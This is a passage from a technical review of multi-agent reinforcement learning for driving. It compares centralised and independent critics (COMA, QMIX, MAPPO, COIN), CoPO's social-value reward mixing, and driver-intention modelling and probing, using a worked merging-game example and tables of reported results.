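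In small StarCraft battles, COMA clearly outperformed other actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with controllers with access to the full state. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard example of a counterfactual baseline.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, introduced, has no separate policy network. Each agent estimates values $Q_a$ for its own actions from its own history, and during training a mixing network combines them into a team value $Q_{tot}$ under one constraint:

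$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

The constraint guarantees that if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action also maximises $Q_{tot}$. The agents can therefore act separately, without searching through every combination of actions.

The merging game breaks the constraint. If A's own value is higher for going than for yielding, $Q_{tot}$ must rank going at least as high as yielding for A, whatever B does. But the team does better if A goes when B yields (4 against 0) and yields when B goes (4 against −20). Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. If all four outcomes are equally common, the closest fit by least squares is −20 for the crash and 2.67 for each of the other three. QMIX would learn to avoid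 the crash, but not that one car going is better than both waiting. VDN, a simpler predecessor that adds up the agents' values, does worse. Its closest fit gives 7 to both cars yielding, whose true value is 0, and only −3 to each outcome in which one car goes and the other yields.

In a real merge, one car usually moves first, and the other can respond to what it observes. The limitation matters most when both cars commit at the same time.

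In MAPPO, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) explains, each agent's policy takes its local observation, a central critic uses the global state, and the resulting advantage goes into PPO's usual clipped objective. In its simplest form the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the critic scores states in this way, it has no table of fixed entries. In the merging game, $V$ is the average payoff under both cars' current policies. If A always goes, $V$ falls from 1.7 to −3.5 as B's policy changes, just as a local estimate would. A central $V$ can help where the global state includes something that a car can't observe, such as another driver's destination or a cyclist behind a lorry, but the merging game has no such hidden information.

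| Method | What the critic estimates | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Each agent's return, from all observations and actions | Can differ between agents |
| COMA | The team's return, with a baseline for each agent | Shared |
| QMIX | The team's return, as a mix of the agents' own values | Shared |
| MAPPO | Return from the global state | Usually shared, but can differ with one critic per agent |

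Sources disagree about the last row. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes MAPPO, like MADDPG, as learning a separate critic for every agent, which allows different rewards. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists MAPPO among methods for teams with shared rewards. The difference comes from how people set MAPPO up, since nothing in its clipped update requires agents to share a reward. MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many other methods have adopted its central critic.

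### Why traffic rarely has a team reward

The COMA paper describes the coordination of autonomous vehicles as a naturally cooperative problem, which fits a fleet whose vehicles share a goal. In *CoopDistill*, for instance, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train connected vehicles with MAPPO on a collective return that rewards traffic progress and completed trips. A planner based on a potential game supplies a default decision, and the system replaces it with the learned manoeuvre only if a short simulation predicts that the change is feasible and useful. In merging, roundabout and intersection tests, the success rate was 2.1 to 27.1 percentage points higher than with the planner alone, and they observed no collisions. But these vehicles can exchange their motion and intentions, and the fallback planner makes some of the decisions, so the result is little evidence about learning to coordinate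 without messages.

Chang and colleagues point out that ordinary traffic is mixed-motive and has no such common return. A team reward would also be the same whoever waits. In the merging game, the team receives 4 whichever car goes, so a car could give way at every meeting without lowering the team's reward, though its passenger might object.

In *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025) considered training simulated traffic with MAPPO but decided against it because of its shared reward. They used independent PPO instead, which gives each car its own reward and advantage. Their network still processes one shared view of all the cars and the map, so the cars can share information in training without sharing a reward.

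### Cars that enter and leave

A critic with a fixed list of inputs has trouble when a car drives away, and the list gets long with many cars. In the experiments below, which use the lightweight driving simulator MetaDrive, a car may observe 91 numbers, so the observations of 40 cars come to 3,640. Scoring every combination of actions would be impractical, since 30 cars with only two actions each have more than a billion combinations. COMA avoids this by taking the other agents' actions as inputs and outputting values only for one agent's own actions, so its output stays the same size as agents are added and its input grows in proportion to their number.

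One way to handle a changing number of cars is a mean-field critic, which averages the states of nearby cars so that its input always has the same size. However, the average hides which car is about to cut in. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses an attention network that accepts any number of active agents. Its version of the counterfactual baseline takes the observations and actions of all the other agents but only the observation of the agent it is evaluating.

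A local critic avoids these problems. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of energy markets that describes both designs, notes that with independent PPO each agent's network stays the same size however many agents join. However, nothing in the method helps an agent work out its own contribution. Many recent driving systems use local critics despite this drawback. SHRED, for example, has separate value networks for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, whose input is each road user's own encoding of the scene.

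### Central against independent training in driving

The most detailed recent comparison is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*. COIN gives each car two kinds of critic. A local one predicts the car's own return from its own observation and action. A central one predicts the average reward of all active cars from everyone's states and actions. The policy maximises

$$Q^I(o_i, a_i) + \big[\,Q^G(o_i, s, a_i, a_{-i}) - V_b(o_i, s, a_{-i})\,\big]$$

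where $s$ stands for the states of all the cars and $V_b$ is a counterfactual baseline that leaves out car $i$'s action. Inside the central critic, one module learns how each other car affects this car's next observation and reward, and a graph attention network then weighs all the cars by relevance.

The learning rule is a variant of TD3 and is closely related to the one in MADDPG. Zhang and colleagues trained every method eight times and tested each run on 20 new random seeds, which gives 160 episodes per method. The table lists the percentage of cars that arrived, followed by the percentage that collided.

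| Method | Intersection, 30 cars | Roundabout, 40 cars | Bottleneck, 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 70.0 / 18.0 | 67.0 / 10.5 | 71.5 / 11.1 |
| PPO with a central critic | 65.7 / 24.4 | 71.6 / 20.2 | 70.1 / 14.2 |
| Independent TD3 | 72.7 / 21.8 | 81.1 / 12.1 | 87.9 / 6.6 |
| COIN without its two modules | 67.6 / 22.7 | 80.1 / 8.2 | not reported |
| COIN | 88.8 / 3.9 | 90.7 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 1.6 |

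(For the bottleneck, the paper's results table gives 20 cars and its text 15.)

COIN has by far the best results in all three scenes, but the first two rows best isolate the effect of a central critic because they otherwise use the same learning algorithm. In that comparison, the central critic increased collisions in all three scenes and raised the success rate only in the roundabout. With independent PPO, about 15% of the cars in the roundabout neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, which suggests gridlock. With the central critic, almost none were stuck, but twice as many crashed.

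COIN also trains its policy to maximise the average reward as well as its own. Without its two modules, COIN did no better than independent TD3 at the intersection and about the same in the roundabout. A plain central critic and a global reward were therefore not enough, and the benefit depended on how the critic represented the other cars. Restricting the attention network to cars within 40 metres cut success at the intersection from 88.8% to 83.3%, so distant cars seem to matter too. The comparison doesn't include a version of independent TD3 with the global reward and only local critics, which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the central critic.

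COIN's counterfactual baseline probably contributes little. In COMA, the baseline reduces noise because the update multiplies the advantage by the probability gradient of a sampled action. COIN's policy is instead updated using the critic's gradient with respect to the action. The baseline $V_b$ doesn't depend on that action, so subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged. It could help only indirectly, if training it improves layers it shares with the critic.

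The choice of learning algorithm also matters. In the bottleneck, independent TD3 beat independent PPO by 16 points, about twice COIN's lead over independent TD3. Speed can be misleading when many cars crash. At the intersection, successful cars took fewer steps under independent TD3 than under COIN (469 against 510), but more than a fifth of all cars under independent TD3 crashed. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports the same problem at a simulated tollgate, where some baselines had short average episodes because most cars had crashed, leaving the road clear for the rest.

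The evidence for central critics is slightly more favourable in route choice, where MAPPO ended with shorter trips than independent PPO in the experiment by Psarou and colleagues. Overall, the driving evidence supports central critics only when they are well designed.

### A reward that includes the neighbours

Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO) keeps the critics local and changes the reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* to simulate traffic in which every car has its own goal. In their view, purely selfish training produces aggressive drivers, and training on the sum of everyone's rewards produces cars that sacrifice themselves for the group. CoPO aims for behaviour between these two extremes.

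It first computes a neighbourhood reward $r^N_i$, the average reward of the cars within a set radius. It then mixes this with the car's own reward:

$$r^C_i = \cos(\phi)\, r_i + \sin(\phi)\, r^N_i$$

The angle $\phi$ comes from social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. At 0° a driver counts only its own reward, at 90° only its neighbours', and at −90° it gains from their losses. In a preliminary roundabout test, Peng and colleagues gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° as an extra input, then tested populations in which every car had the same angle. The success rate peaked at a particular angle.

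Searching for that angle by hand would be slow, so CoPO learns it with a second, outer gradient. Each round works as follows:

1. Every car draws an angle from a normal distribution with mean $\phi_\mu$ and standard deviation $\phi_\sigma$.
2. PPO updates the policy with the mixed advantage $\cos(\phi)A^I + \sin(\phi)A^N$, where $A^I$ is the advantage for the car's own reward and $A^N$ the one for its neighbours'.
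3. The outer step estimates how a different $\phi_\mu$ or $\phi_\sigma$ would have changed this update, and whether the change would have raised the average reward of all active cars. It then moves both parameters in the better direction.

With $\Phi = (\phi_\mu, \phi_\sigma)$ and $J^G$ for the average reward of all cars over time, step 3 is an application of the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\Phi J^G(\theta_{\text{new}}) = \nabla_{\theta_{\text{new}}} J^G(\theta_{\text{new}})\; \nabla_\Phi \theta_{\text{new}}$$

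Suppose both cars in the merging game start out selfish and go half the time. If A yields instead of going, B's expected payoff rises by 6 and the average of the two payoffs rises by 5. Giving B's payoff more weight would push A towards yielding, which also raises the average, so the outer step increases the angle. The angle would fall if helping a neighbour made traffic as a whole worse off.

CoPO trains four networks: a policy and three critics, one each for the car's own, neighbourhood and global rewards. All four take only the car's local observation as input. Training is centralised only in that it uses the other cars' rewards.

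### Results in five traffic scenes

Peng and colleagues built five MetaDrive environments: a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights, a tollgate where each car must stop for three seconds, a two-way bottleneck, and a car park with eight spaces. They repeated each experiment eight times, with about a million simulator steps per run. Their baselines were independent PPO, PPO with a mean-field critic, and a curriculum that gradually adds cars. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their goal.

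| Environment | Cars at start | Independent PPO | Mean-field critic | Curriculum | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Car park | 10 | 61.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |

CoPO has the highest average in every scene. The margin is largest at the intersection, where cars trained with the other methods rushed into the middle and blocked it. It is smallest in the roundabout, where it is within the variation between runs. The mean-field critic did worse than independent PPO in four of the five scenes. Adding central critics to CoPO also lowered its success rate, and it made training unstable in some environments. Peng and colleagues suspect that the constantly changing set of neighbours is the cause.

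Their other tests support combining a car's own reward with the rewards of other cars. Cars that maximised the average reward of all cars had a success rate of 0% in every scene, because no car could learn how its own driving affected the average. Cars that maximised only the neighbourhood reward had success rates of 57 to 72% in four scenes but 6% in the car park. COIN also uses the average reward of all cars, but it may avoid the 0% success rate because it keeps each car's own reward as well.

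The evidence for learning the angle is more mixed. With a fixed distribution centred on 0°, which makes drivers selfish on average, the success rate at the intersection was still 70.2%, well above that of independent PPO. At the tollgate, the same setting reached 60.5%, far below independent PPO. Something other than drivers' average concern for others must also affect these results.

CoPO's lead over independent PPO shrank when Zhang and colleagues reran CoPO for COIN with the official code and settings. At the intersection, the lead fell from 18 points to 5. In the roundabout it was 2 points, and in the bottleneck CoPO was slightly behind. Most of the change at the intersection came from independent PPO, which scored 60.5% in the original and 70.0% in the rerun. CoPO's approach may still be sound, but the original results are weak evidence of how much it helps.

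### The merging game at 45 degrees

Now give both drivers an angle of 45° and count the other car as the only neighbour. (Taken literally, CoPO's formula also includes the car itself, at distance zero. This example leaves it out.) The sine and cosine are both 0.71, so each driver gets 0.71 times the sum of the two payoffs:

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −14.1, −14.1 | 2.8, 2.8 |
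| **Car A yields** | 2.8, 2.8 | 0, 0 |

Both stable outcomes now give each driver the same reward, so neither has a reason to prefer going first. But they must still agree on which of them goes first. If they don't, they crash or wait, as before.

The drivers also become more careful. If the other car yields with probability $q$, going is worth $4q - 20(1-q)$ and yielding is worth $4(1-q)$, both multiplied by 0.71. Going is therefore better only when $q$ exceeds $6/7$, or 86%, up from 11/14, or 79%, for a selfish driver. If other cars yield 80% of the time, a selfish driver goes but a driver at 45° yields.

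If two such drivers have no way to break the tie and settle at the unstable equilibrium, they crash in one meeting out of 49 instead of one in 22, but both wait in 73% of meetings, up from 62%. More concern for the other driver doesn't remove the standoff either. At 90° each driver would rather the other went first, and the threshold rises again, to 13/14. At −45°, where each driver values only its lead over the other, a crash carries no penalty because both lose equally. Going is then always better, so they crash every time.

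### How much concern do other drivers have?

Two routing studies suggest that giving moderate weight to other drivers helps. Both include a car's marginal cost in its reward, meaning the travel time its choice of route adds for others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) found that this improved results for the whole system and, to the researchers' surprise, for the individual cars. In a simulation of Ingolstadt, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) found that when 40% of vehicles chose routes selfishly, everyone else's travel time rose by 1.7%, compared with 1.1% when those vehicles had the social reward. When the researchers increased the social weight, however, the system failed to reach the performance they wanted, much as CoPO's cars did when they were rewarded only for their neighbours'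 results.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how much the human driver of the other car cares about others, and this surely varies from person to person. Suppose A has an angle of 45°, B is selfish, both are learning, and each yields 80% of the time at first. For A, 80% is below the threshold of 86%, so A learns to yield more. For B, it is above the threshold of 79%, so B learns to go more. They settle on a convention where B always goes first, which gives B 3 and A 1 at every meeting. A considerate policy is safe here, but it gives up priority to anyone less considerate.

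*SocialDriveGen* (2025) separates concern for oneself from concern for others instead of placing both on the single scale. On that scale, a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own, can end up at the same point as a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own. *SocialDriveGen* also argues that a driver can't weigh another driver's whole reward, because part of it depends on a destination the first driver can't observe. Concern can realistically extend only to what the first driver can infer, such as the other's safety and comfort.

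CoPO partly addresses this objection. It needs the other cars' rewards only during training, when the simulator supplies them, and the trained policy doesn't compute any rewards. It also draws the cars' angles from a distribution, so they train among neighbours that give different weight to others' rewards. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues let a simple heuristic control some of the vehicles, and cars trained with CoPO performed better than those trained with independent PPO.

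Abouelazm and colleagues vary much more widely how the surrounding traffic treats the learning driver. When the parameter $\lambda$ is 1, the other cars actively help the learning driver; at 0 they mostly pursue their own goals, and at −1 they try to obstruct it. The effect fades with distance, and the training procedure adjusts $\lambda$ to the learning driver's performance. Drivers trained this way earned higher rewards than drivers trained in rule-based traffic.

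Neither method identifies which kind of driver a car is facing. A policy trained with both generous and selfish drivers can learn a cautious compromise, but to do better, it must infer from the other car's motion how willing its driver is to give way.

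## Inferring what other drivers intend

An opponent model usually bases its estimate on the other car's motion over the last few seconds. The estimate can be a goal, a type or a next action. It can also be a learned code, which is a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning that training adjusts until it helps predict what the other car does. A policy takes the estimate as an extra input alongside its own observation, while a planner can use it to simulate what the other car will do next.

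The models below describe present behaviour. They assume that a driver's goal or style stays roughly the same for the length of an encounter.

### What a touch of the brakes reveals

Suppose half the drivers in the merging game are yielders, who always let the other car go first, and half are pushers, who never do. Yielders brake early with probability 0.8 and pushers with probability 0.2. Car A observes car B braking early. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that B is a yielder:

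$$P(\text{yielder} \mid \text{brakes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Before the braking, going was worth −3.5 to A and yielding was worth 0.5. After it, going is worth 13 × 0.8 − 10 = 0.4 and yielding is worth 0.2, so A should go. A second, independent braking raises the probability to 0.94, which makes going worth 2.2 and yielding worth 0.06.

A single cue adds little on average, because it is only just strong enough to change the driver's decision. A driver with no cue always yields and averages 0.5. The average is 0.6 with one chance to observe whether B brakes and 1.24 with two. It would be 2 if the driver knew B's type for certain.

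This calculation assumes that the observations are independent. A policy that observes traffic ten times a second records one long press of the brake pedal as many observations. If it counts the press twice, it estimates a probability of 0.94 when the correct value is still 0.8.

The estimate also depends on the mix of drivers. If only one driver in ten is a yielder, seeing a driver brake once raises the probability that they are a yielder to just 0.31, and going is then worth −6.0. A model that still assumes an even mix gives a probability of 0.8, so A enters the gap.

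Worse, early braking can stop distinguishing yielders from pushers. Suppose the population changes so that both brake early equally often, perhaps because of a new speed bump. The true probability that a driver who brakes early is a yielder is then still 0.5, and going is worth −3.5. The old model still gives 0.8 after one braking and 0.94 after two, so more observations of braking move its estimate further from the true value.

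### Drivers who reason about each other

Types can also describe how deeply a driver reasons about other drivers. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver doesn't think about other drivers' choices, and a driver at any higher level assumes the other driver is exactly one level lower. Suppose a level-0 driver in the merging game goes. A level-1 driver expects this and yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, and goes. So A needs to estimate B's level to predict what B will do.

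Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, combine this with the assumption that people don't always pick the best action. The probability of an action rises with its expected return $Q$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda Q(a'))}$$

The rationality coefficient $\lambda$ sets how reliably a driver picks the better option. A level-2 driver who expects the other driver to yield values going at 3 and yielding at 0, and so goes 95% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1 but only 65% if $\lambda$ is 0.2.

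Their system is a planner, not a trained policy. It computes the action values for each level in advance. On the road, it keeps a probability for each combination of level and $\lambda$ for up to two nearby cars, and updates them after every move. A tree search then tests sequences of actions against drivers sampled from these probabilities, with a bonus for actions expected to reduce uncertainty about the other drivers. For example, the car can move half a metre towards the next lane, partly to learn from the other driver's reaction.

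In tests with one other car, the planner assigned the correct level a probability above one half in 85 to 87.5% of runs, compared with about 81% without the bonus. Dai and colleagues then tested lane changes in CARLA, where a stopped vehicle ahead forced the car to merge into moving traffic. They compared the planner with NNMPC, a controller that predicts the other cars' paths with a neural network and plans around them. The table gives the average time to merge, then the percentages of runs that ended in a collision and in a timeout.

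| Cars in the target lane | Planner with bonus | Planner without bonus | NNMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 s / 2 / 0 | 7.0 s / 6 / 4 | 20.1 s / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 s / 4 / 2 | 9.0 s / 12 / 8 | 24.7 s / 2 / 0 |
| 6 | 10.2 s / 8 / 6 | 12.6 s / 12 / 10 | 31.5 s / 4 / 16 |

The planner merged about three times as fast as NNMPC, which often stopped and waited for everyone to pass, but it also crashed more. Each figure comes from only 50 runs. Over 150 runs each, the planner crashed 7 times with the bonus and 15 times without it, while NNMPC crashed 3 times. There are too few crashes to be sure of the safety ranking, but the difference in speed is clear.

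The other cars in these tests were IDM cars, which didn't reason in levels, and in half the runs they gave way when the merging car came close. The planner therefore handled drivers outside its own model, although whether a car gives way is simpler to infer than what human drivers do.

### Learning from the simulator's labels

A simulator that creates drivers of different types can also label each driver's type during training, so a network can learn to recognise the types by supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020) used this method at simulated T-intersections and reported a significant improvement over its baselines.

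Li, Isele and colleagues (2023) moved to a harder scene with pedestrians in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*. The learning car turns left from a stop sign across traffic that doesn't have to stop. Each simulated driver is aggressive or conservative with equal probability. Conservative drivers yield 90% of the time and aggressive drivers 10%. The visible differences are slight, because desired speeds range only from about 8.4 to 9.0 metres per second.

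The network estimates both the trait (aggressive or conservative) and the intention (to yield or not). In the merging game, with the same percentages, A does better if it knows B's intention than if it knows only B's trait. If A knows only the trait, it goes when B is conservative, for an average reward of 1.7, and yields when B is aggressive, for 0.9, which averages 1.3 overall. If it knows the intention, it averages 2. But the trait can show earlier, in how B has treated other cars before A arrives.

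Li and colleagues compared five ways to connect the classifier to a policy trained with PPO. The best method kept the two networks separate and gave the policy the true labels during training and the estimated ones during testing. It raised the average completion rate by 76.9% over the same kind of policy without the classifier. Sharing layers between the two networks gave worse results, probably because choosing an action and classifying drivers require different features. Training the policy on estimated labels, which are often wrong and can mislead it, also gave worse results.

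They also checked that the policy used the labels. When they randomly relabelled half of the drivers inferred to be conservative as aggressive, the car crashed less but ran out of time more often. The opposite change caused more crashes.

The classifier remained useful when the share of aggressive drivers rose from 50% in training to 70% or 90% in testing. Without it, many failures in the most aggressive traffic were timeouts, because the car never found a moment to go. This test changes the mix of drivers, like changing the share of yielders in the braking example. Aggressive drivers still keep shorter gaps and drive faster, so their behaviour means the same thing as it did in training.

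Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of training on labels, which is that real drivers aren't labelled and don't divide neatly into two groups.

### Separate codes for style and momentary intent

A model doesn't need labels if it learns from what the other cars do next. *iPLAN* (Wu, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) trains two codes for every nearby car in this way. One represents the driver's lasting style, and the other represents the driver's momentary intent, meaning their immediate reaction to surrounding traffic.

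For the style code, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, processes the other car's recent states. A decoder then has to predict the car's next states from the history and the code, and the prediction error trains both networks. Because a driver's style shouldn't change from one second to the next, the code $\beta$ moves only part of the way towards each new estimate $\tilde\beta_t$:

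$$\beta_t = \eta\, \tilde\beta_t + (1-\eta)\,\beta_{t-1}$$

If $\eta$ were 0.1, the code would take about seven steps to cover half the distance to a new value. The intent code is not smoothed in this way. One network combines the current positions and speeds of all nearby cars with their style codes, a recurrent network adds memory, and another decoder predicts the cars' paths.

The policy takes the current observation and both codes as input. Every learning car trains its own policy, with no shared weights, central critic or messages. Wu and colleagues tested five such cars on a simulated highway among normal, aggressive and conservative drivers. Normal drivers made up 80% of the others in mild traffic and 40% in chaotic traffic. The table gives the percentage of cars that had not crashed by the end of the episode, averaged over 64 episodes.

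| Method | Mild traffic | Chaotic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 67.5 | 19.7 |
| MAPPO | 32.8 | 16.3 |
| Independent PPO | 49.1 | 42.5 |
| iPLAN, style code only | 45.6 | 35.3 |
| iPLAN, intent code only | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| iPLAN, both codes | 68.4 | 67.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement over independent PPO comes from the intent code. With only the style code, the cars did slightly worse than with no codes. Adding the style code to the intent code gained six points in chaotic traffic, but the results with and without it each have a margin of error of about six points. These results only weakly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that cars need the style code in chaotic traffic.

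Two other things may have contributed to the result. The policy receives only the current observation, so the codes also serve as its memory, and some of the gain may come simply from having a memory. The cars with both codes also drove slightly slower in chaotic traffic than those trained with independent PPO (21.6 against 22.3 metres per second). Nearly a third of the cars with both codes still crashed.

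### Prediction as an input and as an exercise

Some systems predict a driver's next manoeuvre without inferring driving style or goals. In *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to choose lanes in recorded German motorway traffic, while IDM controlled the car's speed. A separate network estimated whether each of up to six nearby cars would change lanes within five seconds, and when. They repeated the experiment with five variants of deep Q-learning.

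Averaged over the five variants, the policy had 12.7 collisions per test without information about lane changes, 11.7 with predicted lane changes, and 11.1 with the true ones, taken from the recording. The predictions therefore reduced collisions by 8%, about three-fifths of the 13% reduction achieved with the true lane changes. (Yildirim and colleagues give 8.19% and 15.51%, mostly because they divide by the lower number.)

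The results are noisy, however. In one variant, the predicted lane changes helped more than the true ones, which makes little sense unless chance played a large part. Some collisions were also unavoidable because the other cars were replayed from recordings. The experiment tests whether forecasts help a car keep out of the way, which is easier than using them to negotiate with other drivers.

Prediction can help even if the policy never receives the forecast. Adding it as an extra (auxiliary) task during training forces a network to develop useful internal features. Li and colleagues trained the network that classifies drivers to predict everyone's future path as well. Completed turns increased, and collisions and timeouts fell. The network also became better at recognising traits and intentions, presumably because a driver's type affects the path the car takes.

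Li and colleagues then used the forecasts to estimate which drivers were worth negotiating with. A second predictor, trained in traffic without the learning car, forecasts where each road user would go if the learning car weren't there. The squared distance between the two forecasts is that road user's "interactivity score". A car already in the middle of the junction gets a low score because it will clear the junction anyway, and a car that has to wait for pedestrians also gets a low score. Giving the policy these scores improved its results further, and the benefit tended to grow with the share of aggressive drivers.

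### Models that need other drivers' data only in training

Some opponent models need the other agents' full trajectories even after training. This is a problem on the road, where cars often drop out of view. A more practical design uses the full trajectories only as a training target.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach and also question whether any single definition of intent suits every task. Their system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders that receive only the agent's own observations and previous actions. During training, each encoder's code has to predict something different:

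- the other agents' next actions
- what the other agents currently observe
- the state of the environment several steps ahead
- the agent's own future reward

A mixing layer then combines the four codes $e^k$ into one:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the four weights for each entry add up to 1. A layer trained on the agent's reward sets the weights based on the current situation, so the policy can rely on whichever kind of prediction is useful for the task.

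In the merging game, A can model B by predicting A's own reward, because the only thing about B that matters to A is whether going will bring 3 or −10. A code that predicts this reward has to keep that information and can discard the rest.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX in simplified poker, a pursuit game, a foraging game and simulated football, but not in driving. It matched or beat three earlier opponent models in most settings. All the methods did worse against opponents they hadn't trained with, though MIX usually kept its lead. The most influential code varied by game. Predicting the agent's own reward mattered most in two of the four, but in poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, predicting observations and future states mattered more.

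An opponent model can also hurt performance, depending on what it predicts. One of the earlier models, which predicts a future state, did well in the foraging game, where agents can observe everything. But in one version of the pursuit game, where the agent's view is limited, it did worse than a policy with no opponent model.

### Whether a policy needs a separate model

In the braking example, A only has to count how often B has braked. A network with memory can learn to keep this count if doing so helps it earn reward. *CounterPlay* (2026) relies on this kind of learning. All its simulated drivers share one policy, which acts on each driver's own observation history and reward weights, without separately estimating the other drivers' goals.

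Researchers can look for hidden estimates of this kind with a linear probe. They record a network's internal activations and train a linear classifier to predict, for example, another agent's goal from them. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain this information in a form that later layers could easily use, but this doesn't prove that they do.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) give an early example in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* They used MADDPG to train three agents to spread out over three landmarks, without any module for modelling each other. A probe on an agent's first hidden layer could predict which landmark another agent would end up at with 50 to 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The same kind of probe was less accurate on the raw observations, so training had made the information easier to extract.

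But the agents had also learned fixed habits. In one run with standard MADDPG, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. Agent 3 and its training partners had covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the fixed partners, the rate was 78% when landmark 3 was free, but 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was.

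The probe result and this failure come from different versions of the training. Matiisen and colleagues used the probe on agents trained with their order shuffled in every episode, because fixed habits make goals trivial to predict. Shuffling prevented an agent from relying on which partner was which. These agents did about equally well with familiar and fixed-goal partners. Training each agent with an ensemble of different partners improved results among the trained agents but didn't close the gap with the fixed-goal ones.

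The over-reliant policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* show a similar contrast in traffic. They negotiated intersections without collisions in purpose-built scenes but performed worse than an earlier self-play system on outside benchmarks.

Training conditions seem to determine whether a useful estimate develops. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent agents in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The partners differed in how fast they could do each of two jobs, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The agent was given no information about its partner's speeds and no reward for estimating them.

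Probes could nevertheless recover its partners' speeds from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate during the episode. The agents also worked better with unfamiliar partners than did agents that had no memory or had trained with a single partner. When Mon-Williams and colleagues removed the agent's control over its partner's job, knowing the partner's speed became less useful, and the probes became much less accurate even though the agent had met the same variety of partners.

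The evidence from driving is less encouraging. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed policies trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning on recorded Waymo scenes. The probes predicted where surrounding cars would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 12.5-metre cells. They were more accurate when given the networks' activations than when given the raw input, so the networks had learned something about where other cars were going.

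Before collisions, however, the signal for the car about to be hit became strong only in the last second. That is too late for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop, which takes about two seconds of hard braking. The reinforcement-learning policy rarely crashed, so its results are based on few cases. It also receives only a single moment as input, so it can't take into account that another car braked earlier.

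Jeon and colleagues then tested whether the policies use these predictions. They altered the activations for one surrounding car to match a different future position, and checked whether the learning car's own plan changed. It did in 37 of 58 cases for the reinforcement-learning policy and in 36 of 59 for a simple imitation policy. They read the plan from the activations with another probe, so this shows a change in what the network represents, not in how the car drove. The policies also depended on other cars in ways that had nothing to do with avoiding them. The learning car left the road more often when all other traffic was removed, which should make driving easier.

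To tell whether a separate model is worth having, researchers would need to compare it with a policy that has memory and learns from the same information. The comparisons so far don't do this. In the experiments with MIX, the policy without an opponent model is feed-forward, so it has no memory. Li and colleagues' baseline has memory, and their classifier beat it by a wide margin. But their system also trained on the drivers' true types, which the baseline never received, so the gain may come more from these labels than from the separate network.

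Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, asked more specifically where the benefit comes from. In their game, two players compete for food on a small grid and can see only part of it. A transformer estimates the opponent's destination as a heatmap, which becomes an extra input to the learner's network. They trained the transformer beforehand on games between scripted players, because a learner that starts with useless heatmaps learns to ignore them and doesn't recover.

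Ordinary deep Q-learning had failed training runs in three of the four configurations that learned from one step at a time, while the version with the heatmap never failed. The heatmap version also kept an advantage against a food-seeking opponent that it hadn't trained with. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heatmap after training, the advantage survived on the map with densely packed food, so there the heatmap had mainly made learning more stable. On the map with scattered food, the learner used the heatmap while playing, and relied on it more when its view was more limited.

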